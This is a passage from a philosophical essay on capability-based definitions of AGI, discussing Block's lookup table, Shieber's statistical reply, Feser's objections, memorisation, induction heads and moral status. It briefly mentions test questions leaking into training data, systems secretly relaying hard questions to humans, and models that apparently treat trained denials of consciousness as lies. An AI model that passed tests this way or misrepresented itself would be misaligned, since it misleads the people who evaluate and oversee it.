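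The argument so far has a gap, because a judge tries only a few conversations and a table containing just those would be tiny. Shieber fills the gap by comparing the test to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red area, it is very unlikely that less than half the board is red. Similarly, if a judge picks 100 conversations at random, a machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would cope with at least 75 of them in fewer than about one in 500 tests. With 1,000 conversations, that limit falls to about one in 10²⁷. So a machine that passes can almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a table of half of them is still far too big to exist.

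### Is a limit on size a condition on inner workings?

Block expected somebody to defend the definition by adding that the machine must not need an astronomical amount of searching or storage. He replied that adding this condition concedes his point, because it concerns what happens inside the machine.

He is right about that, but Shieber shows that a judge can check the condition from outside. Suppose a hotel guest arrives with one small suitcase and appears in a different outfit every day for a year. We can be sure without opening the suitcase that she didn't bring all her clothes in it. Someone who trusts performance tests must therefore accept that inner workings matter to intelligence, but doesn't have to inspect them.

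The condition is also far from an account of what intelligence is, because it rules out only one method of producing behaviour. Block doesn't claim to have such an account. He says his machine lacks the necessary "richness" of information processing, and wishes he could say more about what that is. He also imagines Martians who talk, trade and write for our academic journals, but whose minds work by quite different mechanisms. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. So we can exclude one way of producing behaviour without believing that all intelligent beings produce it in the same way.

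Shieber's calculation does not rule out other mindless machines. Block suggests combining a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA was a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out key words and turning people's statements into questions. It was so convincing that its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Shieber claims only to have answered the argument from memorisation, and accepts that a different argument against the test might succeed.

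### What intelligence is and how we detect it

Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses Chen and colleagues of neglecting the difference between asking what would make it true that a machine is intelligent and asking what would lead us to judge that it is. He thinks we can't answer the second question properly until we have answered the first.

He compares them to a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and then announces he has found some. The miner may be right, but he can't show it using his definition, because pyrite would fit it too. Feser says that abilities in mathematics, language and science follow from intelligence, just as water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of what it is made of. In his view, the essence of intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions, and reason logically from one proposition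 to another.

The distinction is a good one, but we can often detect a thing reliably without knowing its essence. Miners could tell gold from pyrite long before anyone had heard of protons. Gold flattens under a hammer, while pyrite shatters, and gold leaves a yellow streak on unglazed porcelain, while pyrite leaves a dark one. Feser's miner can get the better tests he needs without learning atomic physics. Chen and colleagues could say that this is why they rely on many kinds of evidence and not on conversation alone.

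Feser could reply that pyrite fails some of the tests, whereas a simulation of intelligence might pass them all. He thinks we already know from how computers work that they only simulate intelligence. Like Searle, he says programs respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. He compares AI to Penn and Teller's stage magic, which we know isn't real magic, however impressive it is, because sleight of hand can't produce real magic.

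But brain cells also seem to respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings. One of Feser's readers asked how people come to understand words, given that they too learn language through physical signals. Feser, who refers readers to his book *Immortal Souls*, may well think that brain cells alone can't explain this understanding. His argument would then depend on a view of the human mind that many of his opponents reject, not just on facts about computers.

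The comparison with magic also fails for many important tasks. A magician only seems to saw a woman in half, but a machine that seems to prove a theorem has produced a proof if mathematicians can find no mistake in it.

Another reader asked whether, on Feser's view, there is anything computers will never be able to do. In the post, Feser says that more data and better algorithms can make the simulation more convincing, and he names no task at which it will always fail. If there is no such task, he can accept that a machine might meet the capability definition of AGI and still deny that it is intelligent, much as the Vatican does in *Antiqua et Nova*.

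People who say intelligence requires more than performance sometimes name requirements that a performance test could cover. Wang and Ji say that real intelligence requires "depth", which includes keeping a continuous identity over time. Their example is a student who says one day that the Earth is round and the next day that it is flat, and can't explain why he changed his mind. An examiner could easily test whether a machine does the same, so anyone who thinks this kind of consistency matters could add it to the list of tasks.

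### Essences and ordinary causes

Somebody who doesn't care what intelligence is may still need to look inside a machine to explain how that particular system produces a particular result. An ordinary causal explanation like this doesn't require finding an essence that all intelligent things share.

Someone who uses a capability-based definition of AGI often needs to know how a particular system does what it does, but not what all intelligent systems have in common or whether a borderline case is really intelligent. An engineer checking whether a bridge can carry a very heavy lorry is in the same position. She needs to know how that bridge holds up its load, but not what a stone arch and a suspension bridge have in common, or whether a fallen log across a stream is really a bridge.

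### From tasks tried to tasks untried

Nobody can test a machine on everything a human can do, so any claim that it can do everything goes beyond the evidence. Suppose an examiner tests whether two systems can multiply by giving them 500 problems with three-digit numbers, and both get every answer right. One system does long multiplication, while the other had seen the problems before and memorised the answers. If she then picks a problem at random from the 810,000 possible ones, the first system will get it right and the second will almost certainly have no answer.

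AI companies face a version of this problem. In a comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, someone who works on computer vision says many people suspect that test questions often leak into the training data, because the companies collect so much of the internet. He adds that the companies aren't necessarily cheating on purpose.

The examiner can catch the memoriser without looking inside it. If she picks 20 new problems at random from the 810,000, a system with 500 stored answers has almost no chance of solving them all. Even a system that had stored half the answers would get all 20 right only about once in a million attempts. Shieber's dartboard relies on the same reasoning, which doesn't depend on how the system gets its answers.

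But suppose a third system has stored all 810,000 answers, which would take up about as much space as a photograph on a phone. No test with three-digit numbers can distinguish it from the system that does long multiplication. With four-digit numbers, the system that does long multiplication will still get the answers right, while the one that stored its answers will fail completely. To predict this without testing it, the examiner has to know how each system works. She could add four-digit problems to her test, but then she would face the same question about five-digit numbers.

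Random testing supports conclusions only about the tasks that the examiner samples from. She could list all the three-digit problems, but "everything a human can do" includes jobs that nobody has invented yet, and she can't pick any of those at random. The machine's record with unfamiliar work is useful evidence about these jobs only if whatever produced its earlier successes will also work on them.

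We usually take this for granted with people, as a driving examiner does with a learner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence" that defies familiar patterns of ability by being superhuman at some things and worse than people at others.

Researchers can sometimes trace the computations inside a language model. Another commenter at Leiter Reports points to studies that do this, including work by Anthropic on "induction heads". These are small mechanisms that find an earlier occurrence of the word the model has just read and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story mentions "Professor Quimblethwaite" once, the mechanism helps the model predict "Quimblethwaite" the next time it reads "Professor". This works for newly invented names, so the model can't simply be recalling a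 phrase from its training data.

That gives us a reason to expect the model to succeed with other new names. It is an ordinary causal explanation and doesn't depend on any view about whether the model is intelligent. Similarly, once the examiner knows that a system does long multiplication, she can predict how it will do with larger numbers without knowing the essence of arithmetic or intelligence.

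### Which tasks are cognitive?

People who limit "everything" to cognitive tasks have to decide which tasks count as cognitive. Feser complains that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by cognitive tasks without explaining "cognitive". If a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular.

The circle also lets a critic who believes that no machine is intelligent keep shortening the list of tasks that require intelligence. When a machine learns to multiply, the critic can conclude that multiplication doesn't require intelligence and cross it off. The same can happen with chess, translation and anything else a machine learns to do. No machine could ever be an AGI on this reading, because every task it learned would stop counting.

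The simplest solution is to choose which tasks count using a rule that needs no theory of intelligence. For example, we could count every task that a person can do through a keyboard and a screen. This includes translation and tax returns, and leaves out hairdressing. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, because it also leaves out a lot of the thinking people do during physical work.

A less arbitrary boundary would need a theory of how people do things. For example, we might call a task cognitive if success depends much more on memory, judgement and reasoning than on strength or dexterity. Surgery would then count as cognitive if research showed that good surgeons differ from mediocre ones mostly in knowing when and where to cut, rather than in how steady their hands are.

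Such a theory would explain what causes human performance. It wouldn't have to cover Martians or machines, so it wouldn't need to explain what intelligence is in general. We would need to know the essence of intelligence only to defend the stronger claim that the chosen tasks capture intelligence itself. Someone who wants to know which office jobs a machine can do has no reason to make that claim.

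### Luck and outside help

Saying that a machine "can do" something also makes an implicit claim about causes. A machine that hits keys at random might, by extraordinary luck, type sensible answers to a judge's questions. We wouldn't say that it can hold a conversation, because we wouldn't expect it to do so again.

Examiners can deal with luck by repeating the test. Someone guessing on 20 four-option questions has about one chance in a trillion of getting them all right. A commenter at Leiter Reports suggests a stricter standard, that skill involves doing one thing in order to achieve another. An experienced painter and a child slapping paint on a canvas might make exactly the same movements, but only the painter would show skill. That may be the right account of skill, but for a definition based on capability it is probably enough that the painter could produce the same painting again and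 the child couldn't.

Outside help is harder to deal with, because it can be perfectly reliable. Block tells a story, which he heard was true, about a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. Jones copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, waits for the reply, and plays that reply against the first. Without knowing it, the grandmasters are playing each other. Jones will always either win one game and lose the other or draw both, although he needs to know hardly anything about chess.

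To discover what Jones can do, we have to find out where his moves come from, and then see how he plays without one of the grandmasters. Similarly, a two-way radio gives sensible replies only while a sensible person is at the other end. An examiner testing an AI system also needs to know whether it is secretly passing the hard questions to human staff.

Block's table contains outside help too, since its programmers thought of all its replies. But they finish their work before the judge asks anything, and the replies stay in the machine. That difference matters to someone who cares only about capability. A buyer, for example, needs to know whether the help will still be there after the purchase, no matter who deserves credit for the answers.

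A machine may also have an ability that it didn't show in the test. A paralysed mathematician can still do mathematics, even though she can't write down a proof. To credit a machine with such an ability, we have to say what prevented it from showing it, such as a broken connection or training to refuse certain requests. Block notes that we can describe such conditions in purely physical or functional terms. So we again need to know about causes, but we don't have to settle what the essence of intelligence is.

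### Consciousness and moral status

Capability-based definitions aren't meant to determine whether a machine is conscious or has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. But one commenter at Leiter Reports thinks moral status is among the most important reasons to ask whether language models have human intelligence, because we need to decide how to treat them.

Capability is a poor guide to this. A newborn baby would fail nearly every test in this debate, but it would still be wrong to hurt her. A machine's statements about itself aren't much better. The same commenter points out that developers have trained models to say that they aren't conscious, so these denials aren't evidence either way. He adds that some attempts to build lie detectors for AI suggest that models treat the denials as lies, but the detectors aren't yet very reliable.

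Knowing how a machine works might not tell us whether it is conscious. If we know that a system does long multiplication, we know that it can multiply, but philosophers disagree about whether the question of consciousness can be settled the same way. Block imagines a robot that contains a complete description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say and do, so that it behaves exactly as you would. He doubts that it thinks, and he doubts even more that its calculations about your feelings are themselves feelings. According to Shieber, Block later said that this passage goes too far. But someone who shares the doubt could know every step of the robot's calculations and still not know whether it feels anything.

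It is better to keep these questions out of the definition of AGI, partly because the question of moral status may arise long before any machine can do everything a human can. Most people think a mouse can suffer, even though it can't do any of our jobs.
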